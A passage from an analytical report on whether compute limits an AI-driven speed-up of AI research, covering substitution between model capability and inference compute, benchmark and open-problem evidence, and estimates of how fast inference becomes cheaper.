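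Greenblatt then imagines an automated company with 50 times as many researchers as an ordinary one, all of them world-class and thinking 50 times as fast. If losing labour slows research tenfold, he sees no reason why a similar gain wouldn't speed it up at least tenfold, and his best guess is 20 times. Anyone who expects a much smaller effect has to explain why adding labour stops helping at roughly the level AI companies have today.

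Such an explanation is possible, because extra labour stops helping once a laboratory designs its experiments about as well as anyone can, and today's companies could be close to that point. The slower company also seems so badly off partly because its methods evolved in a world with more researchers per chip. A company that had always worked under those limits would have automated its searches and spread its training runs over more chips. Greenblatt's comparison makes a low ceiling less likely but doesn't rule one out.

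A second argument is historical. Since 2012, compute for AI experiments has grown by about eight orders of magnitude and research labour by only three or four. If the two were strong complements, compute would now be so plentiful relative to labour that companies would spend a shrinking share of their budgets on it. Instead, that share is growing. Davidson accepts this as a reason to put ρ above −0.2 when the input is raw compute, but finds it less convincing when the input is near-frontier experiments, because their number has changed much less.

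### Dividing fixed chips between agents and experiments

A laboratory can often move chips from running AI researchers to running experiments. The CES function shows how it should divide a fixed stock M between inference compute (K) and experimental compute (E) when running AI becomes cheaper. The derivation below is an illustration and comes from none of the works above. With I for inference efficiency and a weight w on AI labour, research effort is

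R = [w·(I·K)^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−w)·E^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1)), with K + E = M.

The laboratory does best when one more chip would add the same amount of research in either use. Setting the two marginal gains equal gives

w · I^((σ−1)/σ) · K^(−1/σ) = (1−w) · E^(−1/σ),

and solving for the division of chips gives

K/E = [w/(1−w)]^σ · I^(σ−1).

If σ is below 1, the exponent on I is negative, so chips should move from agents to experiments as inference efficiency rises. Each chip running agents supplies more AI labour, but that labour is worth less without more experiments. The table shows the share of chips that agents should get, starting from an even split.

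| σ between AI labour and experiments | Inference 4 times as efficient | Inference 100 times as efficient |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 1% |
| 0.5 | 33% | 9% |
| 0.83 (ρ = −0.2) | 44% | 32% |
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 2.58 | 90% | 99.9% |

Whitfill and Wu's two estimates are close to the top and bottom rows, so a laboratory would make opposite decisions depending on which estimate it used. At Davidson's lower limit of ρ = −0.2, the shift towards experiments is mild.

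Suppose σ is 0.5 and inference has become 100 times as efficient. A laboratory that still gives half its chips to agents now has 1.98 times its original research effort. Buying enough chips to double its number of agents would raise research effort by only 0.5%, while using those new chips to double its experiments would raise it by 98%. Without buying any chips, the laboratory could reach 3.31 times its original research effort by cutting the agents' share to 9%, and it would still have 18 times its original AI labour.

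When the chips are divided optimally, the agents' share also equals the elasticity of research effort with respect to inference efficiency. If that share is 9%, a further 10% gain in efficiency would raise research effort by about 0.9%. Capability gains would become less useful in the same way if they only added to the supply of AI labour. In the model of Cunningham and colleagues, a shortage of either experimental or inference compute could make discovery respond less to capability gains, so a falling response would not show which was scarce.

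The derivation assumes that the compute needed per experiment does not fall. If experiments become more efficient as fast as inference does, the best division of chips stays the same, because only the ratio between the two efficiencies matters. Experiments could keep pace if most of them consisted of running models instead of training them. A better model might also choose more informative experiments, which would raise the value of E directly.

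The weight w is also constant here, but in practice it should rise as AI takes over tasks from people. Laboratories could therefore give agents a growing share of their chips for several years even if σ is below 1, then shift chips back towards experiments once little human work remained to automate.

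## How far a more capable model can replace extra inference compute

The views described so far differ on how far a better model can make up for scarce inference compute. Davidson et al. assume a fixed exchange rate between the two, while Tadepalli and Cunningham et al. allow for a bottleneck. Experiments could show which assumption is more accurate.

Evidence that better models gain more from large budgets would not be enough to show a bottleneck, because they also gain more under the working formula, N = K · C^γ, which has no bottleneck.

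A better test is to compare how much inference compute two models need for the same result, and to see how the ratio changes as the result gets harder. The ratio stays the same if σ is 1 and shrinks if σ is above 1. If σ is below 1, the ratio grows until the weaker model cannot get the result with any amount of inference compute. In the earlier invented example with σ = 0.5, a model with a capability of 1 needs 1.3 times as much inference compute as a model with a capability of 10 to supply half a unit of AI labour, 1.9 times as much for one unit and 9.1 times as much for 1.8 units, and it can never supply 2 units. The better model saves very little compute when supplying small amounts of labour, so a laboratory that is short of inference compute would gain little from it.

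### The exchange rates of 2023

In *Trading off compute in training and inference*, Villalobos and Atkinson (2023) estimated how much training compute can replace inference compute, and vice versa, at the same performance. One of their cases is AlphaCode, a DeepMind system that solves programming contest problems by writing many candidate programs and keeping the best. With about 30 times more inference compute, AlphaCode can match a version trained with ten times more compute.

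They looked for the range over which such trades are worthwhile, and ended it where the marginal exchange rate became worse than six to one.

| Technique | Largest change in training compute | Largest change in inference compute |
|---|---|---|
| Training a smaller model on more data | 16-fold | 5-fold |
| Searching more moves ahead in the board game Hex | 40-fold | 40-fold |
| Pruning (removing unneeded weights) | about 10-fold | about 10-fold |
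| Sampling many answers, costly to check | 10-fold | 28-fold |
| Sampling many answers, cheap to check | 1,000-fold | 1,000,000-fold |

Training and inference compute can replace each other within these ranges, but beyond them they behave like strong complements, because no practical amount of extra inference makes up for further cuts in training. Epoch AI's *Train once, deploy many* also describes the tradeoff as limited, often to a few orders of magnitude. A single elasticity of substitution (σ) may not describe this pattern well. A preliminary report that preceded Villalobos and Atkinson's study reached the same conclusion about the CES function, which assumes a constant σ.

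The rate at which extra training replaces inference compute can also change with the level of performance. Among weak Hex programs, 10 times as much training reduced the search needed by a factor of 40. Among strong ones, 40 times as much training reduced it by a factor of only about 13, and close to perfect play, neither could replace the other.

The last row of the table shows a far wider range, which Villalobos and Atkinson observed only in coding problems and formal mathematics. They did not expect many economically relevant tasks to have such a wide range. AI research is a mixed case because a script can check whether a piece of code runs faster, but checking whether a new training method works takes a training run, which uses experimental compute.

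### From exchange rates to γ

To get γ from these rates, take the scale that Cunningham and colleagues use, on which ten times more training compute multiplies C by 10^6.5. If that gain is worth m factors of ten of inference compute, then

10^(6.5γ) = 10^m, so γ = m / 6.5.

For most language tasks, Villalobos and Atkinson expected that 10 to 100 times more inference compute would make up for 10 times less training compute. That puts m between 1 and 2 and γ between 0.15 and 0.31, which matches the 0.15 to 0.3 that Cunningham and colleagues derive from the same report.

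Besides relying on old data, this estimate describes replacing a better model with more inference, whereas a laboratory short of inference compute needs to know how much inference a better model can replace. For this, Villalobos and Atkinson expected that cutting inference compute tenfold would require 10 to 100 times more training compute, which gives an m of 0.5 to 1 and a γ of only 0.08 to 0.15. This lower range is not a clean estimate of γ either, because the techniques behind it make a model smaller without making it more capable, which is closer to a gain in inference efficiency.

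The 2023 figures also concern compute spent on one answer, while K in the formula determines how many AI researchers a laboratory can run. Making thirty times as many attempts at one problem will usually achieve less than having thirty times as many researchers work on different problems. A model that matches the extra attempts is therefore worth less than a thirtyfold increase in researchers, and γ would be lower than the calculation suggests.

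The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation concerned with the risks of advanced AI, made a newer comparison in *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*. It used GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. To score 70%, models in one band of training compute needed 111,300 tokens (the pieces of text a model processes), and models with a tenth of the training compute needed 1.6 million. That is 14 times as many, or about 1.2 orders of magnitude (MIRI gives 1.4), which implies a γ of 0.18. But a token from a smaller model takes less compute. If the models followed the Chinchilla rule, the smaller ones would use about a third as much compute per token, which would lower γ to 0.10.

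Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* gives a similar exchange rate, but it adds little independent evidence because it relies partly on Villalobos and Atkinson. None of these estimates is based on research tasks.

### Experiments with several models and several budgets

*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026), a UK AI Security Institute study, varied both the model and the inference budget. It compared three generations of models from Anthropic and three from OpenAI, released between May 2025 and March 2026, on five benchmarks. Each model could work far beyond the usual token limit and submit up to 999 answers. In half of the runs, the model learned after each submission whether it was right. The study also used earlier data from two sets of hacking tasks.

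| Benchmark | Usual budget, in tokens | Largest budget tested | Average gain in score |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (expert mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 points |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 points |
| TerminalBench (work on a command line) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 points |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 points |
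| HealthBench (medical advice) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 points |

The small gains on the two software benchmarks are weaker evidence than they seem, because the usual budgets were already large and the tests less than doubled them.

Newer models generally reached higher scores with large inference budgets. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models stopped improving early as the budget grew, while later models mostly kept gaining. On every benchmark that McFadyen and colleagues analysed task by task, later models solved more tasks, often the harder ones. But on FrontierMath and Humanity's Last Exam, they did not use significantly fewer tokens on the tasks they could solve. These results fit the pattern expected if model capability and inference compute are complements, because better models saved little inference on problems within reach but, with enough inference, solved problems that weaker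 models could not.

The pattern is less clear elsewhere. Newer models did use fewer tokens for the tasks they solved on both software benchmarks, HealthBench and one set of hacking tasks. The FrontierMath sample had only 12 problems. Models may also differ in how much compute they use per token, so equal token budgets may not mean equal inference compute.

Extra inference can stop helping when a task is beyond a model's ability, and also when the model has mastered most of it. In a simulated network attack with 32 steps, both the oldest model tested, Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the newest, Claude Mythos Preview, stopped gaining from more tokens. McFadyen and colleagues think the older model had reached the limit of its ability, while the newer one had already completed most of the steps. A better model can therefore raise or lower the value of extra inference, depending on how hard the task is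 for it. Research may stay hard for models longer than a fixed test does, because laboratories can move on to harder questions.

Trying again also helps more when the model gets feedback. On Humanity's Last Exam, repeated submissions added 25 points when the model learned whether each answer was correct, and 9 points when it did not. Even the 9-point gain overstates the model's performance, because McFadyen and colleagues gave credit for any correct submission, including one that the model later abandoned. A researcher with an open question has no answer key, so the extra gain from feedback would often be missing.

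### The Erdős problems

Open problems in mathematics are closer to research because nobody knows the answers in advance. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom gave five models one attempt at each of 68 unsolved conjectures posed or popularised by Paul Erdős. Each attempt ended at $300 of spending or 72 hours of work. A solution had to be a proof or disproof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check proofs. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two, and the other four models (GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5) solved none.

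The working formula predicts much the same result, even though this looks like a case where money cannot replace a better model. Epoch AI's *AI in math* puts Astra at 166 on the capability index and GPT-5.6 Sol at 162. With γ between 0.15 and 0.3, that four-point gap is equivalent to 1.8 to 3.3 times as much inference compute. Across all of Astra's attempts at problem 74, the easier of the two problems for Astra, the median cost of a solution was $167. GPT-5.6 Sol would then need about $300 to $550, so its failure with $300 isn't surprising even at σ = 1. The general index may also understate Astra's lead in mathematics, since Astra is stronger there than in most other areas.

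Adamczewski and Bloom then made more attempts with Astra, often with larger budgets, which raised its total from two solved problems to five. All the attempts together cost more than $220,000, compared with about $20,000 for the benchmark run. Astra therefore solved 2.5 times as many problems for about 11 times the cost, an elasticity of roughly 0.4. This estimate is very rough because some of the money was spent re-solving the first two problems and the attempts followed no fixed plan.

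| Problem | Attempts that solved it | Cost of each solution |
|---|---|---|
| 74 | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 1 | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 548 | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | 1 of 3 | $617 |

Larger budgets and repeated attempts clearly helped with the last three problems but not with most of the others, since another 172 completed attempts at 56 problems produced no solution. Extra inference therefore helped Astra with a narrow range of problems that it could just about solve. With a better model, extra inference would probably help with harder problems, and some of the current ones would take little compute.

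The extra runs used only Astra, so they cannot show whether it gained more from the money than a weaker model would have. If GPT-5.6 Sol still solved nothing with $5,000 per problem, that would suggest that model capability and inference compute are strong complements. If it solved problem 74 for $500, that would strongly support the working formula. Adamczewski and Bloom call for a systematic study of how the number of solutions grows with spending.

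Results from inside AI companies do not fill this gap. According to thezvi in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, OpenAI put the token cost of Astra's solutions to ten other open problems at about $2,000, or $200 a problem, whereas Adamczewski and Bloom's benchmark run implies about $10,000 per solution. The comparison is weak evidence about the value of inference, because companies tend to announce their successes without their failures. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) counts 17 of the 68 problems as solved by 29 October, many of them in a release of more than 700 proofs by OpenAI that month. Such results would help only if companies also reported the number of attempts and the budget behind each.

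The Erdős problems still differ from most AI research because someone else has chosen the question and a computer can check the answer with certainty. Part of the budget also goes to translating an argument into Lean, which can be a huge task. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) describes an earlier AI proof that took 18 pages in ordinary mathematical language and 1.2 million lines in Lean.

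### Searching for better code and faster training

Some AI systems already do AI research tasks that laboratories need. AlphaEvolve uses a language model to propose changes to a program, scores each version automatically and builds on the best ones. Other agents have tuned the training of the small NanoGPT model or adapted small models to answer questions. Checking the results of these tasks takes few resources, so a weaker model can compensate by making more attempts.

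These results are less informative about how model capability and inference budget interact. AlphaEvolve's discoveries came from both a model and a long search, so they don't show what a better model would have found with half the search. *PostTrainBench*, a 2026 benchmark, gives agents a fixed time to improve a small model. This is useful for ranking agents, but doesn't show how the gap between them would change with a different time limit. METR's NanoGPT experiment varied spending, but not across several generations of models.

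The other evidence suggests that a better model should need less inference compute to find improvements that today's agents already find. Where current agents have run out of ideas, it should make a larger inference budget more useful. But no amount of inference can go past a natural limit. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of a piece of low-level code that runs at 50% of its possible efficiency, so researchers can improve it at most twofold. As code like that approaches its limit, the returns to both better models and more attempts fall.

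The same paper reports that models generally beat people given 8 to 40 hours on optimisation problems, but do poorly at complex debugging. It also predicts that AI will help most where results take few resources to verify, such as making inference cheaper, and less with new architectures, which take many resources to test. Results from code search may therefore overstate how far extra attempts can replace capability in the rest of AI research.

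### Giving agents a whole research question

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested AI agents on research that has no automatic score. They took the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. One question was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was how to detect that a model for tables of data is receiving unfamiliar inputs. For each question, an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had $3,000 in model credits, separate credits for experiments and six days to write a paper. The original authors then graded the results.

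Both papers failed, scoring 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had done all the engineering, including hundreds of experiments, but they rejected their best ideas after small, unconvincing tests. The agent working on personas had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. Both agents left more than half of their model credits unspent, although they could see the balance and had instructions to use the rest.

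Inference compute was not the scarce input for these agents. They left credits unspent, so a larger allowance would presumably have made no difference. This does not prove that more inference is useless, because the agents managed their resources badly. A laboratory could use more inference by starting 50 agents on the same question, preventing them from stopping early and picking the best paper.

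That would only work if something could recognise the best paper. The agents had other AI systems review their drafts, and the agents' own reviewer never recommended acceptance in 15 rounds. The reviews raised many of the faults that the human experts later found, but mixed them with minor complaints. The agents responded by adding caveats to their claims instead of changing the research. Kirgis and colleagues think this may be a sign that AI is better at judging research than doing it. But both papers were bad, so the researchers cannot tell whether the reviewer was judging well or would have rejected any paper.

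A run with GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the questions failed in similar ways, so the result doesn't depend on a single model. But five runs, two of them pilots, are too few to measure a trend. The graders also knew that an AI had written the papers, and they had already answered the questions in their own way. The study shows that today's agents can be unable to turn extra inference into good research. If a better model removed that weakness, extra inference would become more valuable, so the two would act as complements.

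### Research taste

Much of what the agents lacked was *research taste*, AI researchers' term for the ability to judge which questions and experiments are worth pursuing. Taste matters especially for inference compute because choosing an experiment may take far less computing power than running it. A model with better taste could then speed up research even if a laboratory had few chips for running AI agents.

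Evidence on the research taste of current models is mixed. Cunningham and colleagues cite an Anthropic comparison in which Claude Mythos Preview made better research decisions than human researchers 64% of the time, up from 50% for models released in 2025. But in the study by Kirgis and colleagues, agents did badly when they had to make such decisions over six days and deal with the consequences. Cunningham and colleagues leave modelling taste to future work.

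A simple calculation, not taken from any of these works, shows how taste and inference compute could interact. Suppose a model proposes n experiments, scores them and runs the highest-scoring one. The proposals' true values follow a normal distribution, and their correlation with the scores measures the model's taste. The table shows how many standard deviations better than average the chosen experiment is.

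| Taste (correlation with true value) | 10 proposals | 100 proposals | 1,000 proposals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.31 | 0.50 | 0.65 |
| 0.4 | 0.62 | 1.00 | 1.30 |
| 0.8 | 1.23 | 2.01 | 2.59 |

Improving taste from a low level replaces a great deal of inference. A judge with a taste of 0.4 achieves almost as much with 10 proposals as a judge at 0.2 achieves with 1,000. The judge at 0.2 would need more than a billion proposals to match what a judge at 0.8 achieves with 10. But better taste also makes extra inference more valuable. Going from 10 proposals to 1,000 adds 0.34 standard deviations at a taste of 0.2 and 1.36 at a taste of 0.8.

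Good taste helps a model choose among proposals, so it doesn't help if the laboratory has only enough inference compute to generate one. In the same calculation, choosing from ten proposals gives nearly half the benefit of choosing from a thousand. A moderate shortage of inference compute would therefore do limited harm if each proposal takes little compute, and much more harm if a good proposal takes a model days of reading and analysis.

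### A grid of models and budgets

To settle this, researchers would have to run several models on the same real research problems, each with several inference budgets. They could use the method of Kirgis and colleagues, with questions from unpublished papers, but would need more questions, several runs of each combination of model and budget, and graders who do not know which combination produced a paper. Every run should have the same compute for experiments, because otherwise an agent with more inference might also get to run more experiments.

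Budgets should count compute as well as dollars, since prices change and a company's own costs differ from what it charges customers. For each budget, researchers should also compare one long run with many short ones. McFadyen and colleagues found that dividing tokens among separate attempts worked best for self-contained questions and worst for tasks in a persistent environment, which are more like research.

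The main result would be the ratio from the start of this section, which is how much more inference an older model needs to match the quality of a newer model's work. A constant ratio would support a constant γ and a fixed exchange rate like Davidson's. A ratio that was small for modest results and grew without limit for ambitious ones would support the bottleneck Cunningham and colleagues describe. The grid should also include small budgets, because if the bottleneck exists, a better model would barely improve the work there.

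Testing four models on ten questions, with three runs of each combination at budgets of $100, $1,000 and $10,000, would cost about $1.3 million in inference. Adding a $100,000 budget would raise that to about $13 million, which a leading AI company could afford. Grading might be harder, because even without the $100,000 budget the experiment would produce 360 papers, and Kirgis and colleagues needed days of expert time for each review.

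## How fast a given level of ability becomes cheaper to run

Slow growth in chips matters less if inference efficiency rises quickly. The results of Tadepalli's simulation depend more on how quickly it rises than on any other input. At his central value for staff growth, his efficiency condition is met only if inference efficiency improves more than about 2.4-fold a year. Outsiders cannot observe inference efficiency directly, so most estimates start from prices.

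### From token prices to efficiency

AI companies mostly charge by the token, but the price of a finished task also depends on how many tokens the model uses and how often it fails. If an attempt costs $2 and half of all attempts succeed, a finished task costs $4 on average.

A model with expensive tokens can therefore cost about as much per task as one with cheap tokens, if it uses fewer of them. In *MKA* (2026), a test of AI agents on professional tasks, GPT-6 Astra used 2.43 million tokens per task and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon used 7.05 million. Astra still cost slightly more, $6.03 per task compared with $5.63, because its average price per token was about three times as high.

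The price of a task also includes the provider's profit or loss and the price of its chips. Suppose a customer pays $6 for a task that costs the provider $3 to run. A year later, the customer pays $1 and the provider spends 80 cents. The price has fallen sixfold, but the provider's cost has fallen only 3.75-fold. If computing power has also become 30% cheaper, the compute needed for the task has fallen about 2.6-fold, which is the gain in inference efficiency.

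### What it costs to reach a benchmark score

Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, worked back from prices to efficiency. They collected archived token prices from April 2024 to November 2025, using the cheapest provider of each model. They then multiplied these prices by the number of tokens, including reasoning tokens, that each model had used on a benchmark. This gave the cost of running the whole benchmark, to which they fitted the equation

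log(price) = β₀ + β₁ · logit(score) + β₂ · t.

The logit, ln(score/(1−score)), spreads out scores near 0% and 100%, where a small change in score can reflect a large change in ability. The coefficient β₂ is the yearly change in the log price of reaching a given score.

Gundlach and colleagues' main sample leaves out any model that was worse and more expensive than an earlier one. In this sample, the price of a given score fell 5.3-fold a year on GPQA Diamond, the set of science questions, and 11.7-fold a year on AIME, which consists of competition mathematics problems. On SWE-bench Verified, a software engineering benchmark, it fell 4.7-fold a year, but with only 13 data points the estimate is also consistent with no fall. They summarise the results as a 5- to 10-fold fall a year.

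Gundlach and colleagues repeated the calculation for open-weight models to separate the effect of algorithms from that of profit margins. Any provider can download and run these models, so competition should keep their prices close to the cost of the chips. On GPQA Diamond, the prices fell 4.6-fold a year. After removing the effect of cheaper hardware, using an estimate that chips of a given performance become 30% cheaper each year, they found a gain of 3.22-fold a year, with a 90% confidence interval of 1.54 to 6.75. They attribute this gain to algorithms in a broad sense that includes better training data and distillation. The figure for AIME was almost the same, at 3.28.

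The estimate depends heavily on which models the sample includes. When it includes every open model, the GPQA figure drops from 3.22 to 0.85, which would mean efficiency fell slightly. Gundlach and colleagues point out that developers also optimise models for speed and for abilities the benchmark does not test. Since a laboratory would normally use the cheapest model that can do a job, the restricted sample is the better guide. But it also leaves out disappointing new models, which probably makes progress look somewhat faster than it was.

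The rate also varied with ability. Prices fell 31-fold a year among models with the highest GPQA scores and 1.7-fold a year among those with the lowest.

Gundlach and colleagues compare their result with a separate study of energy efficiency, which found a 3.1-fold gain between 2023 and 2025 after controlling for hardware. If that gain took two years, it was only about 1.8-fold a year. Energy use tracks compute more closely than prices do, so the comparison suggests that 3.22 may be too high.

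### The cheapest model and the whole market

Epoch AI's main price series falls faster. *The plunging price of thought* (Roodman, with Luke Emberson, 2026) finds that the cost of reaching a given score has fallen 47% per quarter since 2023, or about 13-fold a year. The report tracks the cheapest model that reaches each score on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games, and counts all the tokens the model uses.

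*AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, a summary of the report (Roodman and Bye, 2026), gives an extreme case. OpenAI's o3 cost about $0.30 per question to reach 75% on GPQA Diamond. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna reached the same score for $0.0004 per question.

The price of reaching a given score falls fastest just after a model first reaches it, at 66% per quarter, or 75-fold a year. Two years later, the rate is 32% per quarter, or 4.7-fold a year. Roodman and Bye suggest that the first company to reach a new level can briefly charge a premium before competition and better technology bring the price down. Pplware's *Nem a eletricidade, nem as baterias* notes that their report does not test this explanation. If this explanation is right, the early fall overstates the benefit to a laboratory, which never pays the premium on its own models. The later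 rate may be a better guide to efficiency. Excluding a 30% yearly fall in hardware costs, it is about 3.3-fold a year, close to the estimate by Gundlach and colleagues.

Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, finds a much slower fall by looking at the whole market instead of the cheapest models. He combined 21,024 list prices with a capability scale built from 4,605 benchmark scores, and estimated that the price per token for a given capability fell by about 40% a year, or 1.7-fold, between January 2025 and July 2026. The capability scale is highly uncertain, and the 95% interval runs from about 1.1-fold to 2.4-fold a year.

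An index that tracks only the price of each model would have missed most of this decline. Companies rarely cut a model's price much after release. Instead, they release a better model at a similar price, so the price of a given level of ability falls in steps. Half of the total decline in Zhu's index occurred in February and September 2025, and the index did not fall from January to July 2026.

Zhu also tried to measure the price of a completed task, but his data neither establish that it fell nor contradict Epoch AI's result. He had only one measurement of how many tokens each model uses, from summer 2026, and had to apply it to all earlier months. His task data also cover only 14 of the 87 models that Epoch AI identified as the cheapest at their level.

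The average price customers pay per token can also fall because they switch to weaker models, even if no model becomes more efficient. American businesses paid 68 cents per million tokens in September, down from $1.15 in March, according to data from the spending platform Ramp reported by Fortune (2026). Over about a month of that period, the share of usage going to frontier models fell from 53% to 45%.

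### Whether reasoning models stay expensive

Although a fixed level of ability becomes cheaper to run, the best available ability has become more expensive. Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running the highest-scoring model rose between 3-fold and 18-fold a year, depending on the benchmark. Both trends can hold at once. In their example, inference becomes ten times cheaper but a slightly higher score requires a hundred times more of it, so the new record costs ten times as much as the old one. Their estimate is rough because only five to seven models set a record on each benchmark.

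This is due in large part to models that reason at length before answering. *The Reasoning Tax* (2026), which analyzes 151 runs on seven benchmarks, finds that these models may produce orders of magnitude more tokens than models that answer directly.

Ord argues that this creates a lasting burden. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) summarises his reasoning. Reinforcement learning mostly helps models by teaching them to make good use of longer outputs, so a company must pay for more inference every time it uses the model, whereas training costs are spread over all uses. Ord also thinks reinforcement learning scales poorly. In OpenAI's charts for o1, its first reasoning model, 100 times more reinforcement learning raised the AIME score from about 33% to 66%, while 100 times more inference raised it from about 20% to 80%. At that rate, matching the gain from inference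 would take 10,000 times more reinforcement learning.

Epoch AI agrees that new abilities are often expensive to run at first but expects those costs to fall quickly. To score about 27% on the FrontierMath benchmark, OpenAI's o4-mini used 43 million output tokens in April 2025, while GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million that December. GPT-5.2's tokens cost roughly three times as much, so the cost of that score fell about threefold in eight months, equivalent to fivefold a year. Epoch AI estimates that costs generally fall 5-fold to 10-fold a year, and attributes this to cheaper hardware, smaller models that imitate larger ones, shorter reasoning and better methods of running a model.

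It also questions the 10,000-fold figure, because OpenAI left the numbers off the horizontal axes of its charts and newer training methods may give better returns. But the reply also has weaknesses. Epoch AI acknowledges that small models trained to imitate large ones tend to be more brittle and do especially well on benchmarks, so part of the measured fall may not carry over to real work. Models below a certain size may also be unable to do complex tasks reliably. The FrontierMath example compares only two models, and McFadyen and colleagues found no significant saving in tokens between generations on the FrontierMath problems they studied.

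Part of the rise in running costs comes from models completing longer tasks. Models may also use more compute on tasks that would take a person the same amount of time, but Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* argues that this probably explains little of the recent progress. Longer tasks do not fully account for the increase that Gundlach and colleagues found, because their benchmark questions stayed the same, although setting a new record did require solving some of the harder ones.

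A laboratory with a fixed stock of chips needs to know how much progress remains if spending per task cannot rise. Gundlach and colleagues estimated this by comparing models with and without an adjustment for running cost. On GPQA Diamond, progress among the best-value models was about half as fast once they held cost fixed. On AIME, it was only about 15% slower. They suggest that reinforcement learning improved mathematics and coding without directly raising inference costs, which conflicts with Ord's account of how reinforcement learning works. The data are too sparse to settle the point, but they suggest that a fixed budget can slow progress much more in some subjects than in others.

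### Training efficiency as a substitute measure

Estimates of training efficiency cover a longer period, but a discovery can change the compute needed to train a model and the compute needed to run it by very different amounts. According to Epoch AI, DistilBERT, a small language model that imitates Google's BERT, kept 97% of BERT's capabilities with 40% fewer parameters and took 3% as much compute to train. That is a 33-fold saving in training, but having 40% fewer parameters reduces the compute needed to run the model only about 1.7-fold. DistilBERT could not exist without BERT, so the training saving disappears if BERT's own training is counted.

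Anson Ho of Epoch AI estimates that training efficiency grows about 10-fold a year across all stages of training, with an 80% interval of 2-fold to 50-fold. Published estimates for pretraining alone range from 1.1-fold to 300-fold. Companies often do not disclose how much compute they used, and benchmarks rarely stay useful long enough to show a long trend. The statistical methods also add error. One of Ho's papers assumed that all laboratories had equally good software at any given time. Parker Whitfill has argued that dropping this assumption could lower the estimated growth rate by as much as a factor of nine.

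Gundlach and colleagues' experiments on scale imply a much lower rate of 2.23-fold a year at 10^23 operations, and most of that comes from algorithms that need large training runs. The experiments did not cover better data or improvements made after pretraining, so they probably miss some progress.

If all this progress came from smaller models, the square-root relation under the Chinchilla rule would convert Ho's 10-fold figure into a 3.2-fold yearly gain in running efficiency, and the 2.23-fold figure into a 1.5-fold gain. Better methods of running models would add to both gains.

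### The rates in one unit

The table shows the main estimates converted to yearly gains. A gain of 2 means the same result costs half as much after a year.

| What becomes cheaper | Source | Gain per year | Months to halve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens at a given capability, whole market | Zhu | 1.7 | 16 |
| Training, from experiments on scale | Epoch AI | 2.2 | 10 |
| A GPQA score, open models, without hardware gains | Gundlach and colleagues | 3.2 | 7 |
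| A given score, two years after a model first reached it | Roodman and Bye | 4.7 | 5 |
| A GPQA score, all best-value models | Gundlach and colleagues | 5.3 | 5 |
| Training, all stages | Epoch AI | 10 | 4 |
| A given score, average of five benchmarks | Roodman | 13 | 3 |
| Tokens at the level of GPT-3.5, 2022 to 2024 | PYMNTS | 19 | 3 |

The last row comes from PYMNTS's *AI Labs Stop Competing on Smarts and Start Competing on Price*, which cites a fall from $20 to $0.07 per million tokens between November 2022 and October 2024. An earlier Epoch AI study of token prices found faster declines, which according to Zhu ranged from 9-fold to 900-fold a year depending on the score. Epoch AI now considers that study poor evidence on this question, partly because it did not account for the long outputs of reasoning models.

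The largest differences between estimates come from the choice of models and scores. Estimates from Gundlach and colleagues' data alone range from 0.85 for all open models, after removing hardware gains, to 31 for the highest-scoring group. Studies that follow the cheapest model at each moment find fast declines because one very efficient release is enough to lower the price. Zhu's index moves more slowly because it also includes models that are poor value.

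Another part of the gap comes from hardware and profit margins, which the higher price estimates include. The period matters too, since prices fell especially fast in the first years after ChatGPT's release.

Models trained to do well on particular tests could distort nearly all of these figures. Zhu found signs of this in six of the nine benchmarks he could check. Removing those six barely changed the ranking of models, but under two of his three statistical methods it lowered the yearly log rate of price decline by 0.4 to 0.5, most of his main estimate of 0.51. A benchmark can therefore rank models correctly and still give a badly wrong rate of decline.

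For AI research, the most relevant estimates are probably those that exclude hardware gains and the early price premium. They cluster around a threefold gain per year, although the energy data suggest something closer to twofold. That range includes the 2.4-fold gain that Tadepalli's efficiency condition requires, so prices are not enough to determine whether AI research meets it. For a laboratory short of chips, even a twofold gain would have the same effect as doubling its inference compute every year for work that its models can already do. The newest and most demanding work would benefit less at first.

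### Figures that laboratories could publish

An AI company could measure inference efficiency much more accurately than anyone can estimate it from prices. It would choose a fixed set of research tasks from its own past work, keep them out of its training data and set a standard that each result must meet. For every new model, it would record the number and type of chips used, how long they ran and how many attempts failed. Knowing the type of chip would let it separate software gains from hardware gains.

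The company would have to run all models at a similar speed, because serving answers faster usually means that each chip does less work in total. It should report one figure for the cheapest model that meets the standard, to show how fast existing AI labour becomes cheaper, and another for its most capable model, to show whether new abilities still come with higher running costs. It should also report easy and hard tasks separately, because the rate varied so much with the score on GPQA Diamond.

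Gundlach and colleagues ask evaluators to publish the price and resources behind every benchmark result, which would improve outsiders' estimates. But only the companies know how much compute their models use. A company that wants to keep its costs secret could publish only the year-to-year change. To find out whether the gains could sustain an acceleration, researchers would also need to know how much research effort produced them.

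## How much inference compute research receives, and whether it limits progress yet

Efficiency gains determine how much work each chip can do. The size of the AI workforce also depends on how many chips a company has and how many it gives to research agents. Outsiders can estimate how many chips a company has, but they have almost no data on how many go to research agents.

### The stock of chips

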